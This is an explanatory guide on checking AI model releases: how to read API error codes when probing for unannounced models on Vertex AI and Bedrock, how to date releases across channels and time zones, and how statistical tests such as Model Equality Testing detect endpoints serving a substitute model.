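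Engineers can prevent the leak by giving the same reply in both cases, as Google's design rules for its own interfaces ask. Under Google's *Authorization checks*, a service must check permission first, and a refusal should include the words "or it might not exist". For delete requests, Google's *Standard methods* requires a 403 for anyone without permission, whether or not the thing exists. A service may return a 404, meaning the thing doesn't exist, only to callers with permission.

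The rules also contain an exception that could still reveal whether a model exists. If a service can't determine who has permission for a resource because the resource doesn't exist, it should check whether the caller may read the collection that would contain it, and if so return 404. A customer who may browse Anthropic's models on Google Cloud would then get a 404 for an invented name and a 403 for a registered model that is closed to that customer. Someone without valid credentials would fail the collection check and get a 403 for every name. Google hasn't confirmed that its model endpoints work this way, but the replies people reported in February 2026 fit the pattern.

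A bare 403 still doesn't prove that a model exists. The documentation of protoutil, an independent library for interfaces in Google's style, says under *PermissionDeniedError* that the underlying error doesn't imply that "the requested entity exists". The HTTP specification, which defines the status codes, instead lets a server return 404 to callers who have no right to know whether something exists. Google rejects that approach because it makes faults harder to track down. So a 404 may conceal a real model on a service that takes the specification's approach, while a service that follows Google's rules may return a 403 for an invented name.

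A tester needs control probes, which are requests for model names whose status the tester already knows. A request for a valid model that the account can use should return HTTP 200. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the key, the project or the region, and the tester can't rely on the other replies. A request for an invented name, in the same form as the real ones, shows how the service handles a name it has never registered. If a request for an unannounced model gets the identical reply, the tester has learned nothing about whether that model exists.

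Testers tend to leave out a third control, a request for a released model that the account isn't approved to use. The reply shows what a refusal looks like on that service and whether it differs from the reply for a model that doesn't exist. Testers have to send the controls at nearly the same time as the main request, using the same account, project, region and endpoint. A handful of ordinary requests is enough, though a provider may not permit even those.

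### The Vertex AI replies of February 2026

The leaked log that named Claude Sonnet 5 came from Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for hosted models, and it prompted people to request that name themselves. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* reports that when a developer named Ben Taleb Jr. ran a script requesting model names from Vertex AI, the invented name claude-sonnet-99 returned 404, while claude-sonnet-5 and Opus 4.6, another unannounced model, returned 403.

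The Reddit user quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 launching soon* repeated the test in a new project and included released models, which returned 200. Made-up names again returned 404, and the two unannounced models returned 403. The user had got only 403s without the project's credentials, so anyone who stopped there could have mistaken a login problem for evidence of unannounced models.

The two tests gave consistent results, so a fault in one person's project is unlikely to explain them. They showed that Vertex AI was treating claude-sonnet-5 and Opus 4.6 differently from unregistered names, most likely because someone had registered those two. Anthropic had not yet mentioned either model in public.

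However, both accounts of the tests are second-hand and give status codes without the wording of the replies, the region or the exact time. The wording matters because, under Google's rules, a refusal should also say that the resource might not exist. Intelligibberish also spells one name "claude-opus-4.6", while Anthropic's identifiers use a hyphen instead of the dot, so it isn't certain which string Taleb sent. Neither account mentions a test with a released model that the project wasn't approved for.

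A 403 reply gave no usable information about when a model would be released. Requests for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 both returned that code, but Opus 4.6 launched on February 5, while Sonnet 5 came out only on June 30, after Sonnet 4.6.

Most observers drew conclusions about timing. The Reddit user expected both models "today, tomorrow or even the next week". Çıtak, in an article dated February 4, wrote that Sonnet 5 might launch on February 3, the date in the leaked identifier. Intelligibberish was more careful and dismissed the benchmark scores and prices then circulating as noise. But it explained a 403 as "something's here, but you can't have it yet", which implies a later release that a status code can't predict.

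Intelligibberish also concluded that Anthropic "clearly" had at least one unreleased model staged on Google's infrastructure. But engineers can register a name long before a model is finished or its weights are copied to the machines, and the company can later use the name for something else. The replies are consistent with the February record being meant for the model that Anthropic released two weeks later as Sonnet 4.6, for the model that came out in June, or for an earlier version of the June model.

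In *Vertex AI error log showing model ID claude-sonnet-5@20260203*, Čupković mistakenly cited a 404 for the Sonnet 5 name as a sign that the model already existed on Google's infrastructure and was awaiting activation. Other people were drawing the same conclusion from a 403. If both codes count as confirmation, the test can't show that a model is absent.

A careful observer could have published this much at the time:

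Vertex AI returns 403 for claude-sonnet-5 and 404 for an invented name of the same form, so it probably has a record of claude-sonnet-5.

### Released models that look absent

The February method works only if a service gives different replies for absent and forbidden models, and OpenAI's API gives the same reply for both. In *"Model Not Found" and Other OpenAI API Errors*, Owen quotes the 404 message for GPT-5.5 Pro: the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". Because this reply is equally likely whether or not the model exists, it isn't evidence either way, and more requests from the same account won't help.

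Vertex AI doesn't always distinguish a model that doesn't exist from one the customer can't access. Carlos_Rossi_Souto got a 404 "not found" reply for Claude Opus 5, a released model. By the reasoning of February, that reply would have meant that Google had no record of Opus 5, but a Vertex 404 can also reflect a lack of permission. *Gemini API returns 404 "does not have access to it"* describes a customer who requested Gemini 1.5 Pro and was told that it "was not found or your project does not have access to it". The reply had the status NOT_FOUND and gave PERMISSION_DENIED as the reason, a more useful detail that would be lost if someone recorded only the 404.

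Customers have also received other error codes there. A project without approval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a 400 with the message that it was "not allowed to use" the model, according to *Getting Access Denied Error When Trying to Access Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The customer whose quotas were stuck at zero got a 429 for Sonnet 5, a released model, without having sent too many requests. A model that used to work can also return a 404, as a customer reports in *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND* about a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had worked for about two months.

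These reports come from different accounts and times, and Google may have changed its software in between. That is another reason to send fresh controls with every test, rather than, for example, using a 404 for an invented name in February as the control for a test in September.

Bedrock can reject a correct model identifier as invalid when the request goes to the wrong region. *BedrockでモデルIDが合っているのに「The provided model identifier is invalid」と出てしまう* (amixedcolor, 2025) describes a request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its basic identifier. Bedrock rejected the request because it required an inference profile, a name that routes requests among several regions. The developer added the prefix for Japan, "jp.", but Bedrock then called the identifier invalid because the request was going to Virginia. The request succeeded when the developer sent it to Tokyo.

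AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon Bedrock API Error Codes* shows further ways to misread a reply. A 404 can mean that the customer hasn't filled in the intended-use form that Anthropic requires. A 403 can mean that a payment failed, that the customer is in a restricted location, or that AWS is still processing the subscription. One permission error returns 400. The accompanying text is often more informative than the code. For instance, AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* includes one message stating that the customer has no access to the model with that identifier and another stating that Bedrock couldn't match the identifier to any model.

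Fuentes explains in *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock* that customers who tried Fable 5 on Bedrock with the usual account settings got a 400 error with the message "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model". The software presumably had to find a rule specific to Fable 5 to produce that message. If an unannounced name got such a reply and an invented name did not, that would be better evidence of a registered model than a plain 403.

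The clearest replies come from services that document what their error codes mean. Kindo returns 403 when a model exists but the customer's organisation has no right to use it, and 400 when Kindo hasn't registered the name. A tester can therefore take a 403 to mean that the model is in Kindo's catalogue, but not that the original developer is offering it to anyone else.

### The reported sighting of Fable 5.1 on Bedrock

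A second sighting, of Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock just before its launch, is much harder to assess than the Vertex AI case. No first-hand account has surfaced, so it isn't clear whether somebody saw a catalogue entry, a page in Amazon's console or an error reply. The difference matters because a catalogue entry would show that Amazon had registered the model, while an error reply might show nothing without controls to compare it with.

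The launch itself is well documented. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives September 1, 2026 as the launch date. AWS (2026) announced that customers could use the model through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS. It also announced that Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever a platform offers the model. (Despite the similar name, this is Anthropic's own category and not the "covered frontier model" of the executive order.)

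Those rules would make an error from Bedrock especially hard to interpret, because an account that hadn't met them could have received one both before and after the launch. The sighting would be usable only if the observer published the full request and reply, along with control probes from the same session. Saved catalogue replies from August 31 and September 1 would be better still. Even then, a trace from the last hours before a launch would add little, because a platform has to register a model before it can sell it.

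### Reading a reply

The interpretations below apply to requests made from the observer's own account. If a check needs access that the account lacks, the observer can only ask the provider or wait for an announcement.

| Reply | Readings it allows | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| 200, with an answer | The account can use a model under this name on this channel. The name may be an alias, and another model may have answered | Save the whole reply, including the model field |
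| 403, while an invented name gets 404 | The service probably has a record of the name. The model may be staged, restricted or unfinished, or the account may have a payment or location problem | Read the message, and compare it with the reply for a released model that the account isn't approved to use |
| 403 for every name, including valid ones | The credentials or the project are at fault | Fix the account until a valid name returns 200, then start again |
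| 404, the same as for an invented name | The model is absent, retired, closed to this account or on another endpoint. On Bedrock, a form may be missing | Read the provider's public list and its documentation for that endpoint and region |
| 404 with "does not exist or you do not have access to it" | The model is absent or forbidden, and the reply can't separate the two | Look for evidence outside the error replies, such as a model list or an announcement |
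| 429 | The account has sent too many requests, or its quota for a released model is zero | Read the quota page, and wait before sending a single request with an invented name as control |
| 400, "identifier is invalid" | The name is wrong, has another channel's spelling or doesn't fit the region | Compare the name and region with the channel's documentation |
| 400, naming a setting or an approval that the model requires | The service probably has a record of the model, and the account doesn't meet a condition | Send an invented name as control, and read the conditions for the model |
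| 500 or 503 | The server failed or was overloaded, which has no bearing on whether the model exists | Try again later, with a valid name as control |
| A catalogue entry, but requests fail | The platform has registered the model, but this account, region or endpoint can't use it yet | Run the platform's availability check, then ask its support staff |

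## Establishing when a model was released

Most release commitments depend on a date, so a checker needs to know when a model was released as well as that it exists. Public claims about that date can be wrong. At least two websites reported that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 on February 3, 2026, almost five months before the actual launch on June 30.

### Several dates for one model

Any of six dates can be treated as a model's release date: the snapshot date (when the developer fixes the weights), first staging, first outside access (usually by an invited tester), availability on each channel, the announcement, and general availability.

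The last three often fall on one day, but a model can reach some channels later than others, even within one company. In *Claude Opus 4.7 has been available for 24+ hours* (2026), a forum user complained on April 17 that Google's coding tool Antigravity still lacked Opus 4.7, although Google's Vertex AI platform already had it.

Sonnet 5's public release on June 30 is well documented. Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, wrote that day that the model "came out this morning", and The Decoder (2026) also reported the release that day. Google Cloud's release notes feed, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, lists the model under the same date. Anthropic quoted early-access partners in its announcement, so some outsiders had the model before the launch, but Anthropic didn't say when they got access.

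| Event | Date for Sonnet 5 | Source | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date | Unknown | None | – |
| First staging | Probably by February 5 | Intelligibberish, on replies from Vertex AI | Not stated |
| First outside access | Before the launch, day unknown | Anthropic | – |
| Available on Google Cloud | June 30 | Google Cloud | Pacific (UTC−7) |
| Available on Bedrock | June 30 | Amazon's log of Claude models | Not stated |
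| Announcement | June 30, morning | Willison | Not stated |
| General availability | Same day as the announcement | Anthropic | Not stated |

A model's release date can depend on the time zone. *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 Closes the Gap* (2026) puts the launch of Sonnet 4.6 at 10:00 Pacific time on February 17, 2026, while AI Insight Log's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 Launches on Chinese New Year with Opus-Level Coding Power* gives February 18. Both dates can be right, because 10:00 in San Francisco was 02:00 on February 18 in Beijing.

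Because of time zones, each calendar date is in effect somewhere on Earth for 50 hours. A release dated "February 17" with no time zone could have happened at any time from 10:00 UTC on February 16 to 12:00 UTC on February 18. A checker should convert times to UTC, keep the source's original wording, and note when the source gives no time zone.

### Dating a release by repeated checks

An observer who watches a channel can date a release without relying on anyone's stated date. If the observer doesn't find the model at time *a* but finds it at time *b*, the model appeared on that channel between *a* and *b*, provided that the check at *a* would have detected it if it had been there.

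A broken API key can make a released model look unavailable, so each check needs to include a control request to a model the account can already use. If the control request succeeds, the key works, but the account may still be ineligible for the model being checked. For example, only approved companies could use Heron 3 in September, so an ordinary account would have missed it all month. Checks from an ordinary account can therefore date only a model's general availability.

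The method also assumes that the model hadn't appeared and disappeared before the first check. *Anthropic updates on Google Cloud*, a forum post about Sonnet 5, said that the suspended Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Someone who started checking during the suspension would have recorded the date Fable 5 returned and could have mistaken it for the launch date.

Suppose Calder opens Heron 3 to everyone on October 1. An observer with ordinary accounts checks for it on Calder's own interface and the cloud platform every six hours, sending a control probe each time. At 12:00 the request for Heron 3 and the control probe both fail on the cloud platform, so that check doesn't count.

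| Time on October 1 (UTC) | Calder's interface | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Absent | Absent |
| 06:00 | Absent | Absent |
| 12:00 | Present | Check failed |
| 18:00 | Present | Present |

Heron 3 appeared on Calder's interface between 06:00 and 12:00, an interval of six hours. On the cloud platform, the 12:00 check failed, so the interval runs from the last valid check without the model, at 06:00, to the first sighting at 18:00, which is twelve hours. In general, if checks run every *h* hours and *n* checks in a row fail just before the first sighting, the interval is (*n* + 1) × *h* hours. A failed check at 00:00 would not have widened the interval, because the later check at 06:00 was valid.

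The observer can't tell which channel had the model first. It could have reached the cloud platform at 07:00 and Calder's interface at 11:00, or Calder's interface at 07:00 and the cloud platform at 17:00. If the observer had wrongly recorded the failed check as "absent", the record would have appeared to show that Calder's interface came first.

The two channels together still narrow down some dates. The model first became available between 06:00 and 12:00, because it was on Calder's interface by 12:00. It was available on both channels by 18:00.

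### What published dates refer to

Few people were running such checks when most models came out, so a checker usually has to rely on published dates, which model lists often include. Anthropic's list gives the date when a model "was released", but doesn't specify whether a release to selected customers counts, which matters for a model like Mythos Preview. If the date is unknown, the list uses a computer's zero date, usually January 1, 1970, as a placeholder. Bedrock's catalogue gives the date a model's life on that platform began, which may differ from Anthropic's date for the same model.

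The date in a model identifier usually marks a version, and the launch can come weeks later. Intelligibberish gives the identifier of Opus 4.5 on Vertex AI as claude-opus-4-5@20251101, which contains the date November 1, 2025. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* list the model as available 23 days later, on November 24.

Cloud release notes show when a model arrived on one platform, and only to the day. Entries in Google Cloud's feed include a clock time, but it is always midnight Pacific, so it adds no information beyond the date.

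The model cards in Amazon's documentation give a single launch date per model, which can hide a gradual rollout. AWS's card *Claude Opus 4.7* gives April 16, 2026, and lists more than thirty regions from which customers can now reach the model. But AWS's *Introducing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model in Amazon Bedrock* named only four launch regions (Northern Virginia, Tokyo, Ireland and Stockholm). The card doesn't show when AWS added the others.

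An article may have been updated after the date at the top. A Google Cloud blog post dated February 5, 2026 now has both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in its title, although Sonnet 4.6 came out twelve days later. Amazon's post on Opus 4.7 is easier to use because it ends with dated notes on two later changes.

Web archives can help date changes to a provider's model page. The Wayback Machine, for example, saves copies of public pages and records the time of each copy in UTC. If one copy lacks a model and a later copy lists it, the provider added it to the page between those two times. But the copies may be days apart, and the provider may have edited the page hours before or after customers got the model. Archives also can't log in to see the model list for a particular account.

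Package histories can also help date a release. Developers publish code libraries that customers' programs use to send requests, and these libraries often contain model names. Public registries keep old versions of a library with their upload times, so a checker can look for the first version that includes a name. This shows that the developer had chosen the name by then, but not that anyone could use the model. The registry's upload time is better evidence than the date on an individual code change, which comes from the programmer's computer and can be set to anything.

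A knowledge cutoff, the approximate date at which a model's training data ends, can't show when the model was released. According to Amazon's model cards, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 both have a January 2026 cutoff, but Opus 4.7 launched on April 16 and Fable 5 launched 54 days later, on June 9 (AWS, *Claude Fable 5*). Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff and launched on September 1, according to AWS. That was about two months after the end of its cutoff month, compared with more than four months for Fable 5. A cutoff can only rule out earlier release dates, since a model trained on data from June can't have been finished in May.

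### The launch reported for February 3

Some websites reported a launch that hadn't happened because of the string claude-sonnet-5@20260203 in a leaked Vertex AI log. WaveSpeed's *Claude Sonnet 5: Everything We Know About Anthropic's Fennec Model* reported that the model had "officially launched on February 3, 2026" and was available through Anthropic's interface, the $20 Claude Pro plan and Vertex AI. *Claude Sonnet 5 Review* gave the same date and added Amazon Bedrock to the list of platforms.

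Any paying customer could have disproved this by looking for the model. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet* (2026), written on February 3, noted that requests for the dated identifier failed and that "a snapshot date isn't a launch date". Two days later, Intelligibberish found that Anthropic still hadn't announced anything. Sonnet 5 launched 147 days after the supposed date, and its identifier on Anthropic's interface was claude-sonnet-5, with no date.

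The agreement between the two false reports adds almost no support to either. Both include a score of 82.1% on a coding benchmark and a feature called "Dev Team" mode, which Intelligibberish had listed among the unverified claims already circulating. Both websites probably drew on the same rumours, so a checker should count them as one source.

It isn't clear what the February 3 date in the string refers to. Çıtak took it as a sign that Anthropic had reached a major internal checkpoint that day. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic is about to drop Sonnet 5 during Super Bowl week* left open whether it meant a checkpoint or a public launch. But Intelligibberish and TestingCatalog both place the leak on the weekend before, January 31 and February 1. If they are right, the string was public before February 3, so it can't record something that happened that day. Somebody would have chosen the date in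 advance, perhaps for a planned launch or just to label a version.

Digital Applied's *Claude Sonnet 5 Fennec Leak* (2026) instead dates the log to February 3 or 4, which would allow for a snapshot finished on the 3rd. But the article is dated January 25, more than a week before the log it describes, so its dating is unreliable. TheWinCentral suggests the name may have been a placeholder, since the next Sonnet model Anthropic released was Sonnet 4.6.

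TestingCatalog also describes outputs from someone who had apparently used an early build of Sonnet 5. If that account is accurate, someone outside Anthropic may have had access months before the launch. But nobody has shown that this build was the model Anthropic released in June, or even that it came from Anthropic, so we can't use the account to determine when people outside the company first had access.

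### Claude Opus 4.7 on Google Cloud

Dates from a platform's own documentation can also conflict. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates the release to April 16. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "available today" on its own products, Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Heroku (2026), a platform for running apps, added it on April 16, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, an entry in the research group's database, gives the same date.

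Google's pages give two earlier dates. Its release notes list the model as available in the entry for April 14. Google Cloud's page for the model gives April 15 as the release date, and *Claude Opus 4.7 on Vertex AI* (Gerstenhaber, 2026), a post dated April 15, announced general availability "today".

Time zones don't explain the gap, because all of April 15 lies between the two dates. Google Cloud's feed timestamps the April 14 entry at midnight Pacific time, which is the time zone of Anthropic's headquarters.

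One explanation is that Google's customers could use the model up to two days before Anthropic announced it, which Anthropic's "available today" doesn't strictly rule out. Another is that Google's staff prepared the pages for a planned date, published them on April 16 and never corrected them.

The second explanation is more likely. Google promises on its model page not to retire Opus 4.7 before April 16, 2027, exactly a year after Anthropic's launch date. The release notes were also early for Opus 4.6, listing it under February 4, a day before Google announced it. The notes match the launch dates for Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so a checker can't just add a day or two to every entry.

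Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is releasing by*, a post for the model reseller CometAPI, Anna (2026) reported that someone had seen the name on a Google quota page and expected a release that week. If customers had been able to use the model since April 14, a reseller watching for it would probably have known. But the post is dated April 15 and places the sighting on April 16, so either one of the dates is wrong or somebody edited the post later.

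The timestamps in Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes*, an automatic tracker, can't settle the matter. The tracker lists its copy of the April 14 note as modified on April 16, which is consistent with late publication, but it also lists the note as first seen in November 2025, five months before the model came out. A saved copy of the release notes from April 14 or 15 could settle the matter, as could a successful reply from the model on Vertex AI on either day.

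### A form for recording a date

A record should cover one event on one channel and give the earliest and latest times it could have happened. This interval shows the uncertainty, and a note can add a single date as the best estimate. For Opus 4.7 on Google Cloud, the earliest time is the start of April 14 in Pacific time, or 07:00 UTC. The latest is 19:02 Eastern time on April 16, or 23:02 UTC, the timestamp on SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026). By then Anthropic had announced that the model was available on Vertex AI.

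| Event and channel | Earliest possible (UTC) | Latest possible (UTC) | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 3, general availability on the cloud platform (invented) | October 1, 06:00 | October 1, 18:00 | The observer's own checks, with control probes | High |
| Opus 4.7, general availability on Anthropic's interface | April 16, 07:00 | April 16, 23:02 | Anthropic, Axios and SiliconANGLE | High |
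| Opus 4.7, general availability on Google Cloud | April 14, 07:00 | April 16, 23:02 | Google Cloud, Anthropic and SiliconANGLE | High for the interval, medium for April 16 as the day |
| Sonnet 5, first outside access | Unknown | June 30, time unknown | Anthropic, quoting early-access partners | High for the latest date; no evidence for the earliest |

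## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Repeated checks can show when a model name started to work, but not which model produces the replies. The invented reseller that sold Heron 2 as heron-3 would have passed every check described so far. A tester has to examine the replies to catch a substitution like that.

### Asking the model its name

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Many models learn their own name in training, so they often answer correctly. But the endpoint's operator can put instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message, and those instructions can include a name.

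Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to identify themselves, 500 times each. The models named their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but nothing more specific. When asked directly about their size or whether their weights were compressed, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up an answer. The researchers then added a system prompt telling three of the models that they were Meta's LLaMA. Identification became much less accurate for all three, although some replies still named the real developer.

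The reseller's Heron 2 could correctly name Calder as its maker, and one line in a system prompt might be enough to make it give its name as Heron 3. A wrong name doesn't prove a substitution either, since models also produce false details about themselves.

### Treating the comparison as a statistical test

A better approach is to compare the endpoint's replies with a reference sample, a set of replies known to come from the authentic model. One reply from each isn't enough, because a model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same request can produce different replies. Switching the randomness off doesn't solve the problem. When Cai and colleagues did this with two small open-weight models and 100 prompts, the commercial endpoints' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

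A tester therefore collects many replies from each side and checks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. The tester starts by assuming that they did (the null hypothesis) and rejects this only if the sets differ more than chance would explain.

The significance level of such a test is the rate of false alarms the tester will accept when the models are the same, often 5%. Its power is the chance of detecting a real difference. A test with 20% power misses four substitutions out of five, so a pass is only weak evidence that the endpoint serves the model it names.

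### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind that needs only text. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a paragraph from a 100-character Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. They collected about 250 replies from each side, an average of ten per prompt, and limited each reply to 50 tokens.

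The test needs a way to score how similar two replies are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, or the same character if only plain text is available. They then combine the scores into a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here *x* and *x′* are two replies from the reference, *y* and *y′* are two replies from the endpoint, *k* is the similarity score, and E is the average over all such pairs. If the reference and the endpoint serve the same model, replies across the two sets are about as similar as replies within each set, so the terms cancel and the result is close to zero. If the models differ, replies within each set are more alike than replies across the sets, and the result is positive.

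Suppose a prompt asks for a three-letter word. The reference model answers "cat", "cat" and "car", and the endpoint answers "cot", "dog" and "dot". The score for two words is the number of positions where their letters match, so "cat" and "cot" score 2.

| Pairs compared | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within the reference | 3, 2, 2 | 7/3 |
| Within the endpoint | 1, 2, 2 | 5/3 |
| Across the two sets | 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7/9 |

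The discrepancy is 7/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9 = 22/9, or about 2.44. The tester can run a permutation test to judge whether that is large. If both sets came from the same model, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" would be arbitrary, so the tester shuffles them repeatedly and recalculates the discrepancy each time.

There are ten ways to split these six words into two groups of three. The real split gives the largest discrepancy, and the next largest is 0.78. The average is zero. The p-value is the share of splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, here 1 in 10, or 0.10. That isn't low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and six words can't give a lower p-value. With four words from each side there are 35 splits, so the p-value could fall to about 0.03. Real tests have too many splits to list, so testers use a random sample of several hundred or more.

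### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on cases where they knew the answer. Most involved quantization, which means storing a model's weights as less precise numbers to save memory and computing costs. They also tested models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that helps a provider recognise its own output later. Across these altered versions, the median power was 77.4% at the 5% level. That median hides large differences between models:

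| Model | Power against 4-bit version | Power against 8-bit version | False alarms with the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B no more often than the original. But it detected every complete swap among 13 models, including five from OpenAI, except some between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%. It also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time.

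The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could produce reference samples on their own machines. They made two, one at full precision and one at the half precision that many providers use, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. They also set a stricter significance level of 1% and repeated each test ten times. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Testing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

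Perplexity and Amazon Bedrock had the most failures, with Perplexity's endpoints failing every test. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

An endpoint can fail the test because of quantization, a watermark or a different randomness setting, so the 11 failures don't mean that 11 endpoints were serving a different model. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but its replies looked less varied than those of Meta's version, which a different randomness setting might explain.

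The reference can also be wrong. Before a chat model sees a message, software wraps it in a template of standard text. The usual template for Llama-3.1 included the current date, but the endpoints appeared not to use it. Gao and colleagues noticed because the endpoints reported a different number of prompt tokens, and they changed their own template to match. Otherwise, they might have reported differences caused by their own template.

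### The rank-based uniformity test

In Model Equality Testing, a tester sends the same prompt again and again, which a dishonest provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. It relies on a local copy of the authentic model for the repetition:

1. The tester chooses 100 prompts from ordinary conversations.
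2. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy.
3. The local copy scores each reply by how surprising it is. At every position the model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply.
4. The tester finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its rank is 0.73. A random number breaks ties.
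5. The tester checks whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the authentic model, its reply comes from the same distribution as the local replies and is equally likely to take any rank among them. If it serves a different model, its replies may be consistently less probable under the local copy, in which case the ranks will cluster near 1. The ranks could also cluster near 0 or in the middle.

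Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For *n* ranks sorted from lowest to highest, where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th, it is:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spread ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the smallest possible value, about 0.02. Ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.78. The tester compares the value with the values that chance would produce if the models were the same.

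To compare the two tests, Zhu and colleagues allowed each of them 100 requests to the endpoint. Model Equality Testing used ten prompts with ten replies each, fewer prompts than in its original design. The rank-based test also needed 10,000 replies from the local copy, which cost computing time but no fees to the provider. The researchers replaced a varying share of the endpoint's replies, from none to all, with replies from a quantized version. These figures are the power averaged over all those shares:

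| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit versions, although the difference was tiny for Llama. Neither test detected 8-bit versions well. The rank-based test did better with complete swaps to another model.

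A formatting detail can cause a false alarm. Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's commercial endpoint for Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and disrupted Model Equality Testing's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

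The rank-based test requires a local copy of the model that can score any reply, which is its main drawback. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let outsiders download Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't use the test on those models.

### Quantized models, mixed replies and log-probabilities

Cai and colleagues evaluated several detection methods and found that those using only text did not reliably detect small changes to a model. They trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

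Benchmark scores didn't help much either. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A tester who can run the test only once or twice couldn't rely on a gap that small to tell the two versions apart.

Cai and colleagues also tried Model Equality Testing on 8-bit versions of three small models and found power below 20%, usually near 5%. For Llama-3 8B, this conflicts with the 79% that Gao and colleagues measured. Cai and colleagues used the permutation method, which can reduce power, while Gao and colleagues drew many fresh reference samples for their main results. It isn't clear that this difference explains such a large gap. A tester should therefore measure power on a known substitute before treating a pass as evidence that the endpoint serves the model it names.

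A substitute model is even harder to detect when the provider mixes its replies with those of the named model. With 70B models, the test could detect a full swap to the 8-bit version. When only 20% of the replies came from that version, the test detected it about 5% of the time, the same as the false-alarm rate. A provider can therefore pass the test while serving a substitute some of the time.

The strongest software-based evidence that Cai and colleagues found was log-probabilities, which some endpoints return with each token to show how likely the model was to produce it. The same model should give nearly the same log-probabilities for the same text, and even quantization or a minor version change shifts them. But they also vary a little with the processor and the software, and the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Many providers return few log-probabilities or none.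 In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic didn't return any.

### Audits of resellers and relays

For closed models, researchers have used the developer's own endpoint as the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the replies come from, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. They found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited 24 endpoints, covering the same eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models on each of three services.

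The main tool was LLMmap, which sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one they advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their replies were unusually different from the official endpoint's.

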